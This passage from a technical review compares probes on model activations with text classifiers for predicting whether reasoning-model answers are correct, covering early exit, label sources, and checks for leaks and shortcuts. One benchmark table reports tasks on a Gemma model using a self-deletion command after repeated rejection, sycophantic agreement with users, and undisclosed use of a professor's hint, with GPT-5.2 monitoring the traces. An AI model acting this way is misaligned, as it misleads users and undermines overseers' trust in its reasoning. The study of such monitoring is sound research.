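| GSM8K | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
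| KnowLogic | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.07) |

The probe trained on logic questions ranked AIME answers as well as the probe trained on AIME, but its calibration error was three times as large.

A change in how often the model is right could cause much of this. If 70% of the answers in a probe's training data are right, its scores reflect that share. Suppose the activations for right answers and for wrong answers are each distributed the same way on AIME as on MATH, and only the share of right answers changes, from 70% to 12%. The log-odds should then be about 2.8 lower for every answer, so an answer that the MATH probe scores at 0.9 would be right only about a third of the time. Correcting this shift requires only enough gold answers to estimate the new share. The correction wouldn't improve the lower AUROCs on KnowLogic, because it doesn't change the order of the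 scores.

#### Why the position matters

At the end of a chunk, the model has just stated an answer, so the label refers to something already in the text. The model can compare that answer with the question and with any earlier answers. Merging a later passage of checking into the chunk may also help, because the chunk then ends after the check and the probe can detect its result. The next token also determines whether the model continues, and uncertainty about the answer probably affects that token.

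At an arbitrary token position, the model may not have given an answer yet. The probe's label then has to come from a later answer, which depends partly on tokens the model hasn't sampled, so even a perfect reading of the activations would leave some uncertainty about the label.

Zhang and colleagues measured the difference on MATH by labelling every paragraph in a chunk according to whether the answer at the end of the chunk was correct. The probe's accuracy peaked at 79%. It was 65% a tenth of the way through the chunk, 69% halfway through and 74% when 95% of the way through. The team concludes that the activations contain information about correctness before the answer appears. That may be so, but about 70% of this model's intermediate answers on MATH were right, so always predicting "right" would probably be more accurate than the probe was a tenth of the way through.

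A probe that reads activations only where the model states an answer is harder to use in a live system, which must first detect each answer. In the study, Gemini detected the answers in finished traces, with the gold answer in its prompt.

The team also trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a related model not trained in long reasoning, and that probe did much worse on MATH. They suggest that training on long reasoning strengthens the signal. But the reasoning model's probe also had more training data, with 6,259 chunks from 1,000 questions, while the other model gave only one response to each question.

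#### Stopping when the probe is confident

To test whether the probe could save computation, Zhang and colleagues stopped each trace at the first intermediate answer whose score exceeded a threshold. They used the Llama-based model on MATH, with a limit of 10,000 tokens:

| Probe threshold | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| No early exit | 88.6% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 88.6% | 19% |
| 0.85 | 88.2% | 24% |

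They compared this with stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers. Stopping at a probe threshold of 0.80 gave 87.4% accuracy, while the fixed rule gave about 82.5% for a similar number of tokens. The probe is therefore useful for deciding which traces to stop, at least on the kind of questions it was trained on. The thresholds come from a curve on the test questions, so a user would have to choose one using other questions with known answers and might save fewer tokens.

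Zhang and colleagues conclude that models contain information about correctness that they fail to use. The tokens saved by stopping early support this only in part, because choosing when to stop also depends on a threshold and on how serious an extra mistake is. The model may not have been trained to make the researchers' trade-off between saving tokens and avoiding mistakes.

### Predicting success before the reasoning ends

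Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, label each prefix of a response by whether the finished response will be right. They used two instruction-following models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which write a few hundred tokens of reasoning. The questions came from AQuA, from an olympiad collection, and from cn-k12, a set of Chinese school exercises. For each model and dataset, they selected 10,000 training responses and 1,000 test responses, half of them right, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

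They cut each response at every tenth of its length and trained a small neural network on the activations of the last token. For comparison, they trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to make the same prediction from the text alone. The table gives the accuracy of the probe first and of the text classifier second:

| Model and questions | Before any reasoning | Halfway | Full response |
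|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AQuA | 60.0% / 53.5% | 60.1% / 53.5% | 69.4% / 50.6% |
| Llama, olympiad | 76.4% / 69.1% | 76.5% / 67.4% | 75.9% / 66.9% |
| Llama, cn-k12 | 69.1% / 66.2% | 67.2% / 64.3% | 70.9% / 62.4% |
| Mistral, AQuA | 64.7% / 60.1% | 65.1% / 63.7% | 80.2% / 71.8% |
| Mistral, olympiad | 71.8% / 68.8% | 74.2% / 68.6% | 75.9% / 69.6% |
| Mistral, cn-k12 | 67.1% / 65.5% | 67.8% / 64.8% | 71.4% / 68.5% |

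The probe does better than the text classifier at all three points, often by only a few percentage points. Between those points the text classifier is sometimes more accurate, as it was at five of the nine intermediate cuts on Mistral's AQuA responses.

The large final jump for Mistral on AQuA may come from the wording of its responses. Mistral's wrong responses often ended with a statement that none of the options matched its result or that the question must contain a mistake. Afzal and colleagues suggest that the text classifier detected such phrases, and the probe could have detected them through the activations.

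On the olympiad questions, Llama's probe was as accurate before the first token as after the last, probably because it was responding to how hard the question was for the model. The researchers tested whether the model had instead settled on its answer very early by interrupting 100 responses and telling it to give its answer. Halfway through, only 28 of the answers matched the final ones, and 22 were right, which suggests that it had not settled early. The test was crude, though, because even after 99% of the response only 57 of the answers matched.

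Afzal and colleagues generated only one response to each question, always choosing the most likely next token, so they couldn't test whether the probe distinguishes a good attempt from a bad one at the same question.

### Scoring single steps

To find where the reasoning behind a wrong answer failed, researchers usually use a process reward model, a separate language model trained to judge each step from the text. *ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a probe of fewer than 10 million parameters, about 1/750 the size of the larger process reward models in the paper's experiments.

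The main version of ReProbe takes the hidden states from every layer at every token in a step. It compresses them, passes them through one small transformer layer so that the tokens can affect each other, and averages the result over the step. A final classifier gives the probability that the step is correct. Another version uses the model's attention weights and next-token logits instead of the hidden states.

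Ni and colleagues trained it on about 32,000 traces from mathematics problems and tested it on mathematics, planning and general knowledge. They measured how well it finds wrong steps with PR-AUC, which is roughly the average share of flagged steps that really are wrong as the probe flags more and more of them. A random score gets about the share of wrong steps in the data, so results on different datasets aren't directly comparable. These are some of the results for Qwen3-8B:

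| Score | MATH | GSM8K | Trip planning | StrategyQA | Average of eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.173 | 0.061 | 0.524 | 0.116 | 0.278 |
| Self-certainty | 0.213 | 0.101 | 0.516 | 0.120 | 0.309 |
| Best process reward model on average | 0.531 | 0.702 | 0.711 | 0.334 | 0.565 |
| ReProbe, labelled by Qwen3-8B | 0.558 | 0.673 | 0.799 | 0.381 | 0.604 |
| ReProbe, labelled by DeepSeek-R1 | 0.534 | 0.650 | 0.793 | 0.344 | 0.582 |

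ReProbe found far more wrong steps than self-certainty did, and it did especially well on planning, which wasn't in its training data. The general-knowledge results are less independent because the team used some questions from StrategyQA and a science dataset to choose which version of the probe to keep.

The advantage was smaller when Ni and colleagues used the scores to choose among ten responses from Qwen3-1.7B in its reasoning mode. Averaged over five datasets, a single response was right 52.8% of the time. ReProbe raised this to 60.6%, but so did choosing by the probability the model gave its own response, which needs no training. The best process reward model reached 63.0%.

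They also measured how much each token affected the score by replacing the activations of one token at a time with the average for the response. The last token of the step had the largest effect in about 40% of steps, and the first in 12.5%. This fits the idea that a probe gets more information from the end of a completed statement than from an arbitrary position.

It may also explain why a simple linear probe worked for Zhang and colleagues but not for ReProbe. Using a linear version of ReProbe, trained to label every token of a wrong step as wrong, lowered the average PR-AUC by 0.124. In a step such as "12 × 12 = 124, so the area is 124", the first few tokens are fine, so training the probe to label them as wrong is of little use.

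### Training without gold answers

Most of these probes need gold answers during training but not when they are used. When gold answers are scarce, researchers can train a probe on labels from another source, and it then learns to predict whatever those labels measure.

#### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt, 2022) proposes a method that replaces the labels with a rule of logic. The method turns each question into a pair of opposite statements. For the ages problem, these could be "Allen will be 109 in ten years: yes" and the same text ending in "no". The rule is that one statement must be true and the other false, even if nobody knows which.

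The model reads both, and the method collects their activations. It subtracts the average of all the "yes" activations from each "yes" statement, and does the same for "no", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. If the probe gives the two statements probabilities p₊ and p₋, the loss is

(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first part of the loss penalises the probe when the two probabilities, p₊ and p₋, don't add up to 1. With only that part, the probe could output 0.5 for both every time, so the second part penalises it unless one of the probabilities is near zero. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01. The score for "yes" is then the average of p₊ and 1 − p₋.

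But 0.1 and 0.9 also give a loss of 0.01. The training therefore doesn't determine whether the probe tracks truth or falsehood, and finding out which requires a few gold answers or an additional assumption.

A probe that detects whether the model would agree with a statement could get as low a loss as one that detects whether the statement is true, because each property holds for exactly one statement in each pair. In the seating problem, the agreement probe would give a high score to 24.

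Zhang and colleagues cite the method as evidence that linear probes can classify correctness without gold answers. The loss above uses no correctness labels, although Wang and colleagues list the method among those that often need them.

#### The model's own answers

The model's final answer is the easiest label to obtain. Boppana et al. and Datta et al. used it, so their probes predict which answer the model will settle on, not whether that answer is correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, even a perfect probe of this kind would mostly predict wrong answers, because the model gets most of the questions wrong.

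The majority answer is a better substitute when the model is usually right. Suppose a model attempts each of 100 questions ten times. On 80 questions, eight attempts are right and form the majority. On the other 20, seven attempts share a wrong answer, two are right and one gives a different wrong answer. Labelling an attempt "right" when it matches the majority then produces these labels:

| | Attempts | Labels that match the gold answer |
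|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 800 | 800 |
| Majority is wrong | 200 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 820 |

The labels are right 82% of the time overall, but only 10% of the time on the 20 questions where the majority answer is wrong. On those questions, every correct attempt is labeled as a mistake. These errors don't average out over many examples because they occur where the model is consistently wrong. The probe therefore learns to give high scores to the same answers that already score too high when judged by agreement between attempts.

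Such a probe can still be worth training because it can estimate from one attempt how much ten attempts would agree, which avoids most of the sampling. Leaving out questions with a narrow majority would make the labels more reliable, but it would also remove many of the hard questions and keep any questions where a large majority of attempts gave the same wrong answer.

#### Another model's judgement

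A second model can label an answer either by comparing it with the gold answer or by judging it without the gold answer.

Zhang and colleagues used Gemini only to compare the model's answers with the gold answers. Afzal and colleagues used GPT-4o mini in the same way, and human markers agreed with its marking on 90.9% to 94.8% of the answers in three test sets. Both methods save marking time but still require gold answers.

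The version of ReProbe that Ni and colleagues call self-supervised still uses gold answers in training. Qwen3-8B labels its own steps, but its prompt contains the gold answer. The paper's conclusion describes training without "verifiable final answers", which doesn't match this procedure. The method avoids human labels for each step, which are much more expensive than a list of final answers. Probes trained on Qwen3-8B's labels also performed better on average than probes trained on labels from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model.

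Without the gold answer, the second model's label can be wrong, and the probe learns to predict that label anyway. Training on these labels helps if the second model is stronger or makes different mistakes. If both models miss the mirror images, the second model will label the wrong answer, 24, as "right".

When mistakes are rare, even an accurate judge can be wrong about many of the steps it marks as mistakes. DeepSeek-R1, which labelled the test steps for ReProbe with access to the gold answer, agreed with human markers on about 90% of steps outside the main mathematics set. If a judge mislabels 10% of right steps and 10% of wrong ones, and 19% of steps are wrong, about the share in StrategyQA, then about a third of the steps it marks as wrong are actually right. These labelling errors affect the reported scores as well as the training.

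### A score with no training

Chain-of-embedding, the method of Wang and colleagues described earlier, also uses activations but has no weights to train. It averages the activations over all the tokens in a response, separately for each layer. This gives a path h₀, h₁, …, h_L through the network. For each move from one layer to the next, M is the distance covered and A is the angle between the two vectors. The simpler of its two scores is

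(1/L) Σ (M(hₗ, hₗ₊₁)/M(h₀, h_L) − A(hₗ, hₗ₊₁)/A(h₀, h_L)),

so a long path raises the score, and large changes of direction lower it. Dividing by the distance and angle between the two ends keeps responses with distant ends from scoring high for that reason alone.

Suppose a network has two layers and its activations have only two numbers. The path starts at (2, 0) and ends at (0, 2), and only the middle point varies:

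| Middle point | Distance of each move | Angle of each move | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.58 | 45° | 0.06 |
| (2, 2) | 2.00 | 45° | 0.21 |
| (4, 4) | 4.47 | 45° | 1.08 |

The angles are the same in all three cases, so the score depends on the length of the path's detour. Wang and colleagues found longer detours in correct answers and compared them to deliberate thinking in people. The method does not depend on this analogy, and averaging over a response removes the order of its reasoning steps.

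Their second score treats each move as a complex number with length M and angle A, averages these numbers over the layers, and takes the length of the average. This limits the effect of one unusually large value.

On two sets of mathematics questions, the simpler score had an average AUROC of 0.694 across seven models, compared with 0.661 for token entropy. On Qwen1.5-7B, however, its AUROC was 0.384, so wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. The second score had an AUROC of 0.772 on that model. Both scores use the same distances and angles from the same responses, and choosing between them requires gold answers.

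A trained probe avoids this problem because its labels determine the sign of each weight. However, it must be retrained for each language model, since the activations of one model have no fixed relation to those of another.

### Checking a probe

A probe has thousands of weights and may be trained on only a few hundred questions, so a good test score can come from a mistake in the experiment.

Shuffling the labels and retraining the probe can reveal whether information is leaking from the training data to the test data. Shuffled labels are unrelated to correctness, so AUROC on test data with shuffled labels should be about 0.5. A much higher value means there is a leak. Boppana and colleagues used a similar control when they trained an attention probe on random labels.

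When each question has many attempts or chunks, giving all the chunks from a question the same random label tests the split for leaks, while giving each chunk its own random label mainly tests for errors in processing the data. Suppose an experiment wrongly puts chunks from the same questions on both sides of the split. If chunks from the same question share a random label, a probe that recognises the question can predict the label, so AUROC stays high and reveals the leak. If each chunk has its own random label, recognising the question doesn't help, so AUROC falls to 0.5 and the leak goes undetected.

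A probe that passes this check could still be using the length of the question, its topic or the wording of the response, so passing doesn't show that the language model has computed whether its answer is right. Afzal and colleagues mention earlier studies in which probes with many training examples did better on random representations than on those of a trained network. Useful comparisons therefore include a classifier given only the text and a probe on a network with random weights.

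Choosing the layer on the test questions can also inflate a probe's measured accuracy. Afzal and colleagues compared all 33 sets of hidden states on those questions and used the best layer for the later cuts. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error is about 1.4 points. If all 33 sets were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would appear about 3 points better than it was. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the actual inflation is smaller, but the probe's lead over the text classifier before any reasoning was also small, at 3 points or less in three of the six cases.

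The remedy is to choose the layer using only the training questions. Cross-validation divides the questions into several parts and tests on each in turn, so the layer has to be chosen again each time, without the part held out for testing. Zhang and colleagues avoid the choice by always using the last layer, and the main version of ReProbe does so by using all the layers.

The probe then needs a test on data from a different source, with ranking and calibration reported separately. In the results above, a probe trained on MATH still had an AUROC of 0.76 on AIME, but its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.28. Someone using it to choose which AIME answers to check first would lose relatively little, but accepting every answer it scores above 0.9 would let through far more wrong answers than those scores imply.

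## Classifiers that read only the text of the reasoning

A text classifier needs only the written reasoning. Unlike a probe, it doesn't need the model's activations, which companies that host commercial models usually don't release. It can be as simple as a weighted word count or as complex as another language model. Researchers also use text classifiers as a baseline for probes.

### Weighting words

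The simplest common method is TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". It gives each word w in a trace the weight

x(w) = (number of times w appears in the trace) × ln(N/n(w)),

where N is the number of traces in the training data and n(w) is the number of those traces that contain w. A word that appears in every trace gets a weight of 0, because ln 1 = 0. A word that appears in only a few traces gets a high weight.

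Suppose there are only two traces, both for the seating problem. Trace A is right: "Fix one person, so 24. Mirror images match, so 12." Trace B is wrong: "Fix one person. Wait, maybe 120? Wait, rotations match, so 24." These are the weights of some of the words:

| Word | Count in A | Count in B | ln(N/n) | Weight in A | Weight in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| mirror | 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
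| 12 | 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| maybe | 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| wait | 0 | 2 | 0.69 | 0 | 1.39 |

Logistic regression then takes the word weights as input, just as a linear probe takes activations. If it learns a constant of 0.5 and coefficients of 0.5 for "mirror", −0.8 for "wait" and 0 for every other word, trace A gets σ(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.69) = 0.70 and trace B gets σ(0.5 − 0.8 × 1.39) = 0.35.

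The method ignores word order, so "12, not 24" and "24, not 12" get the same score. It can still detect hedges such as "maybe" and restarts such as "wait", which vary between attempts at the same question. Topic words such as "rotations" mostly identify the kind of question, so they help only if the model does better on some kinds than on others. The number 12 is the right answer here, but its presence doesn't indicate a correct answer on most other questions.

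### Nine tests of reading and probing

*Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* (Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) compares text classifiers with probes on nine tasks. None of the tasks uses correctness as its label, and most have little to do with correctness. The comparison still shows how much a reader can learn from a trace, and two of the tasks are close to the confidence and agreement scores described above.

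The probes were linear probes, attention probes, and probes on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The text methods were TF-IDF with logistic regression and GPT-5.2 as a monitor. The monitor gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 100, and saw either a few labelled examples or none.

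The score for the yes-or-no tasks is the share of positive cases a method gets right multiplied by the share of negative cases it gets right. A coin flip scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and always giving the same answer scores 0. The scores in this table use this scale unless marked as AUROC. "Familiar" means the training and test data came from the same kind of question.

| What the method predicts | Main result |
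|---|---|
| Whether the reasoning will end within 100 tokens | On unfamiliar data, all probes had an AUROC above 0.90, and GPT-5.2 did worse than chance |
| Whether a Gemma model will use a command to delete itself after a user keeps rejecting its answers | Linear and autoencoder probes did best |
| Whether a trace will raise or lower the confidence the model later states | At most 0.48 on familiar data, near chance on unfamiliar data |
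| Whether the model agrees with a user because of the user's stated view | GPT-5.2 reached 0.825 and a linear probe 0.809 on familiar data; both fell to about chance on unfamiliar data, and TF-IDF lost least |
| Whether the model took its answer from a professor's hint | From familiar to unfamiliar data, GPT-5.2 without examples fell from 0.77 to 0.46 and TF-IDF from 0.65 to 0.40; the attention probe did best on unfamiliar data, at 0.67 |
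| Whether the answer is one the model rarely gives | Most methods near chance on unfamiliar data |
| Whether the trace is unusually long or short for its question | GPT-5.2 and the attention probe did best |
| The entropy of the forced answer | Modest success on familiar data, none on unfamiliar data |
| Which earlier sentences to keep so that the model's answer stays the same | No method did particularly well |

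The last task compares ways of choosing sentences, so most of the probes and classifiers don't apply to it. On six of the nine tasks, the best method without a language model beat the best GPT-5.2 monitor. The probes and word counts had far more labelled data, so Ivanova and colleagues don't conclude that they are better at reading reasoning. For the first task, these methods were trained on 46,160 prefixes, while GPT-5.2 was given a handful of examples at most.

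The first task was also designed to be hard to do from the text alone. Every test prefix stopped just before the model stated an answer, so the reasoning looked nearly finished even when the model was about to check its work again. In one trace, the model checked the same answer 13 times. GPT-5.2 classified 67% to 100% of the prefixes as about to end, although only half were.

#### Predicting the entropy of a forced answer

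In this task, a method takes a prefix of the reasoning and predicts the entropy of the model's answer if it were forced to answer at that point. Ivanova and colleagues interrupted Qwen3-32B after each sentence with "So, the answer is:" and computed the entropy over the option letters. Anyone who can run the model can measure this entropy directly, so predicting it from the text would be most useful for a hosted model that shows its reasoning but doesn't let users interrupt it.

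The training data came from 43 questions, 40 of them graduate-level science questions, with ten traces each and up to 30 cuts per trace. The test used ten other questions, which is few, although the cuts gave 2,919 examples. The score is

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the predictions)/(variance of the true values).

It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the mean, and negative for anything worse than that.

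| Method | R², familiar questions | Median R², four unfamiliar sets |
|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 0.42 | −0.88 |
| GPT-5.2, no examples | 0.25 | −1.64 |
| GPT-5.2, a few examples | 0.24 | −2.28 |
| TF-IDF | 0.15 | Negative |
| Linear and autoencoder probes | Negative | Negative |

On familiar questions, the text therefore contained some information about how settled the answer was, and even word counts captured a little of it. Prefix length can't explain this, since its correlation with entropy was only −0.09. The attention probe did much better than GPT-5.2, but it had trained on more than 12,000 examples.

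By this measure, every method failed on the unfamiliar questions. Ivanova and colleagues suspect that the methods still detect confidence but put it on the wrong scale. Average entropy was 0.03 on a set of reading comprehension questions and 0.45 on a set of logic puzzles, so a method that learned its scale on one kind of question can be far off on another. If the true entropies are 0, 0.1 and 0.2 and a method predicts 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the order is perfect but R² is −12.5. A rank correlation would show whether this happened, but the post reports only R².

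The target also depends on the wording of the interruption. The team compared five phrases with similar meanings on five science questions, and the resulting entropies had an average rank correlation of 0.62. The team calls this broadly robust, but a good part of the rise and fall of entropy within a trace still depends on the phrase.

#### Spotting an unusual answer

The task on rare answers tests whether one attempt can reveal which answer the model usually gives. A method reads one trace and decides whether its answer is the common one or the rare one. Qwen3-32B answered each question at least 200 times, and Ivanova and colleagues kept questions on which the less common answer appeared 10% to 33% of the time. Most were moral dilemmas. For example, the model said yes 77% of the time when asked whether to report a younger sibling for shoplifting.

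For each question, the team used 15 traces with the common answer and 15 with the rare one, matched by length. This means that recognising the question or measuring a trace's length doesn't help the classifier, so the task is similar to comparing traces from the same question.

Most methods scored between 0.25 and 0.41, and GPT-5.2 did better than the probes on familiar questions. TF-IDF scored 0.246 on familiar questions and 0.241 on unfamiliar ones about everyday physical tasks. Both scores are slightly below chance, so TF-IDF had no above-chance performance to lose, although the post calls it the most stable method because it kept 98% of its score. A classifier that used the forced-answer entropy over the trace also scored about 0.25.

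One possible reason is that a single trace contains little information about the other traces the model could have written. An argument for telling the parents will read much the same whether its writer would make it nine times in ten or two times in ten. The result may not hold in mathematics, where a rare answer often comes from a mistake that leaves evidence in the text.

### Labelling what each passage does

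Lee, Queen and Zou (2026), in *ReasonOps*, do predict correctness, and they compare attempts at the same question. They collected 44,662 traces from 12 reasoning models on eight benchmarks and looked at the first three words of every sentence. They kept openings that were common, appeared in at least three benchmarks and contained only common words, which left 5,464. A small language model turned these openings into vectors, and a clustering algorithm sorted them into seven groups:

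| Label | Typical openings |
|---|---|
| Initiating | "let me think", "let me check" |
| Grounding | "I need to", "looking at" |
| Constraining | "we need to", "now we need" |
| Inferring | "so the answer", "thus final answer" |
| Qualifying | "hmm", "but the problem" |
| Hypothesizing | "alternatively perhaps", "for example if" |
| Backtracking | "wait", "wait no" |

Each opening starts a span that runs until the next such opening and takes the label of the first opening's group. This step uses no gold answers. The labels are rough because they depend only on the opening. In the paper's example, "Therefore, the possible integer roots are the factors of −14" counts as hypothesizing. When other language models sorted spans into the seven groups, they agreed with the labels 70% to 76% of the time, compared with 14% by chance.

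Two classifiers then learn from gold answers. The first combines 117 features of the label sequence, such as how often each label appears and which label follows which, with TF-IDF weights for the words in the openings. The weights use 1 + ln(count) instead of the count, so the tenth "wait" adds less than the first. An ensemble of 400 decision trees turns these numbers into a score. The second classifier is a transformer with about 800,000 parameters that reads only the sequence of labels. It learns from pairs of right and wrong attempts at the same question to score the right one higher.

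These are within-question AUROCs, with each classifier trained and tested on the same benchmark. Lee and colleagues kept all attempts at a question on the same side of every split. The last column comes from giving each model its own finished reasoning and asking whether the answer is right.

| Benchmark | Decision trees | Transformer | Number of "wait" spans | Trace length | Model rereads its own work |
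|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.838 | 0.797 | 0.679 | 0.500 | 0.501 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 0.795 | 0.732 | 0.591 | 0.574 | 0.496 |
| GPQA | 0.703 | 0.691 | 0.602 | 0.591 | 0.526 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.639 | 0.638 | 0.633 | 0.587 | 0.520 |
| MATH | 0.570 | 0.662 | 0.517 | 0.407 | 0.504 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.559 | 0.556 | 0.499 | 0.559 | 0.578 |
| Overall | 0.723 | 0.703 | 0.603 | 0.551 | 0.512 |

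The classifiers did far better than the simple counts on AIME and on programming. On MMLU-Pro, counting the word "wait" worked almost as well as 400 decision trees. Results on MATH and ARC-Challenge are less certain because about 95% of the attempts were right, leaving few wrong ones to compare. The overall figures also leave out BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, partly because the labels had almost no predictive value there.

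Trace length is a weak and inconsistent signal. Its overall AUROC of 0.551 depends on learning separately for each benchmark whether long traces are a good or a bad sign. With one rule for all six benchmarks, the AUROC falls to 0.507.

#### When hedging is a bad sign

Correct attempts generally contain more grounding, constraining and inferring, while incorrect ones contain more hypothesizing and qualifying, but this pattern depends on how hard the question is. Lee and colleagues subtracted the share of the three hesitant labels (qualifying, hypothesizing and backtracking) from the share of the other four. On questions that more than two-thirds of the models solved, the difference was 44 points for correct attempts and 7.5 for incorrect ones, and it predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.76. On questions that fewer than a third of the models solved, the AUROC was 0.48, which is about chance.

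Hesitation may mean that the model has missed something when the question is easy, but it may just be part of working through a hard one. Most backtracking is also minor. Of 1,294 instances on GPQA that Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified, 85% rechecked a single calculation or fact, and only 1.6% gave up the current strategy.

#### Partial traces

The transformer can score an unfinished trace without retraining. When trained on all six benchmarks together, it had a within-question AUROC of 0.605 after the first 10% of the spans, 0.664 after half and 0.701 at the end. On AIME, its AUROC at the same points was 0.645, 0.740 and 0.801. The decision trees, which Lee and colleagues retrained for each length, reached 0.620, 0.661 and 0.699 overall. These differences between the two methods hardly matter, but it is convenient to use the same classifier at every length. In live use, one could count the spans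 written so far but not calculate what share of the full trace they make up.

#### Recognising the model instead of the mistake

Attempts at the same question in this study come from 12 models, with up to five from each, so at most 4 of the other 59 attempts come from the same model as any given attempt. The within-question AUROC therefore mostly compares attempts by different models, and a classifier can do well by recognising the stronger model's style.

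Suppose two models each make ten attempts at a question, and the stronger model gets nine right and the weaker one five. A classifier gives 1 to every attempt from the stronger model and 0 to every attempt from the weaker one. Of the 84 pairs of a right and a wrong attempt, the right attempt has the higher score in 45, the same score in 34 and the lower score in 5. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (45 + 17)/84 = 0.74. Although the classifier's score depends only on which model made the attempt, its AUROC is higher than either overall figure in the table.

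The same features that Lee and colleagues used to predict correctness had 80% accuracy in identifying which of the 12 models wrote a trace, compared with 8% by chance. Recognising the model could also explain why the AUROC is already above 0.6 after a tenth of the trace. The classifiers may detect real mistakes as well, but showing this requires comparing right and wrong attempts from one model. Until someone makes that comparison, 0.70 is weak evidence that the classifiers could choose the best of ten attempts by a single model.

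### Asking a language model to judge the reasoning

Language models are surprisingly poor at judging their own reasoning, given that they can read the argument itself rather than just count its words. Lee and colleagues found that the models called right and wrong attempts correct at similar rates. The AUROC was 0.512, which means that if every verdict is a plain yes or no, right attempts got a "yes" only 2.4 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Results were similarly poor when the models judged unfinished traces, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.56.

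A model that leaves out the mirror images while solving the seating problem will probably leave them out again when it checks its answer. The trace is also written as an argument for its conclusion, and every step in it can look valid if the mistake was a missing step.

Lee and colleagues take the near-chance results on partial traces to confirm that their signal comes from the structure of the reasoning and not its content. The comparison can't establish this, because their classifiers were trained on thousands of gold answers and the self-check was trained on none. A fairer test would be to train a language model on the full text with the same gold answers.

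A stronger reader can do much better. Ivanova and colleagues first tried a version of the professor task in which the hint could point to a wrong answer. GPT-5.2 detected which traces had followed the hint, with an AUROC above 0.96, often just by checking whether the answer was right, so it was evidently good at judging correctness on those questions. But a monitor that can solve the question may be comparing the answer with its own solution and hardly using the reasoning. If so, it will be least reliable on questions it can't solve, where its judgement would be most useful.

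### Text classifiers as a test for probes

To show that the activations contain information that the text doesn't, a probe must beat the best available text classifier on the same questions. Afzal and colleagues, for example, compared their probe with BERT.

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) applies the test before the model writes anything. The probes use the activations at the end of a factual question, while the competing classifiers use the question's words, numeric features such as its length and the year it mentions, its subject area, and in one version a label for its expected difficulty. Kazei reports the margin between the best probe and the best of these classifiers.

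A probe can be highly accurate but only slightly better than a classifier that reads only the text. A probe on Qwen3-1.7B identified whether a question concerned events after the model's training data ended with 98.2% accuracy. The best text classifier reached 95.2%, mostly because the questions mention a year. In predicting answer correctness on the same 784 questions, the probe beat the text classifiers by only 2.4 points, which is within the variation between test splits.

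The margins for correctness were larger on two established sets of trivia questions, and they depended heavily on the model:

| Model | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.4 points | 9.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.8 points | Not tested |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9 points | 21.3 points |

Llama often declines to answer, so a probe might predict refusals instead of mistakes. After Kazei removed the refusals, margins of 20.8 and 17.7 points remained. Size doesn't explain the gap, because Qwen3-4B is larger than the Llama model. Kazei suggests that Llama's extra training to refuse questions it would get wrong strengthened the signal, but the two families differ in many other ways.

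Kazei also found that, for two of the three models, the activations were clearly better than the question at predicting whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer. A model decides whether to refuse, so its network has to compute that decision somewhere, but correctness also depends on the world, and the network need not represent it.

These margins are slightly inflated because the probe score is the best of 29 layers, while the text score is the best of only four classifiers. Kazei's results with shuffled labels suggest that margins of about one point are not meaningful. The text classifiers are also simple, and a stronger one might close more of the gap.

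#### The same test during the reasoning

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) applies the test along a reasoning trace. The model, Qwen3-8B, reads a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. The probe predicts that decision, so the study concerns commitment, not correctness.

| Point in the reasoning | AUROC |
|---|---|
| TF-IDF on the conversation | 0.631 |
| Probe before any reasoning | 0.664 |
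| Probe at 25%, 50% and 75% | 0.64 to 0.68 |
| Probe at the end | 0.976 |

Before the reasoning, the probe adds almost no information beyond the words of the conversation. When Mendi and Bent trained the same model to decide without reasoning, a probe at that point reached 0.997, while the text classifier reached 0.621. In that case, the activations contained a decision that the classifier couldn't recover from word counts.

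The jump to 0.976 is harder to interpret because by then the model has usually written down what it is about to do, and the TF-IDF classifier reads only the conversation, not the reasoning. Mendi and Bent warn that a probe at the end of a trace may just recover what the model has written. Ruling this out requires a text classifier trained on the same labels as the probe and given the same prefix.

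### Shortcuts and balanced data

Any trained classifier will use whatever predicts its labels, including features that have nothing to do with the quality of the reasoning. Length is the easiest to see. Suppose a classifier has to predict whether the reasoning is about to end, and the data contains these 100 prefixes:

| | About to end | Not about to end |
|---|---|---|
| Short prefixes | 10 | 40 |
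| Long prefixes | 40 | 10 |

Answering "about to end" for every long prefix is right 80% of the time. Keeping only ten prefixes from each of the four groups leaves 40, and the same rule is then right half the time. Any accuracy above that must come from something other than length. Ivanova and colleagues balance their test data this way within every 500-token range of lengths. Balancing discards data, 60% of it in this example.

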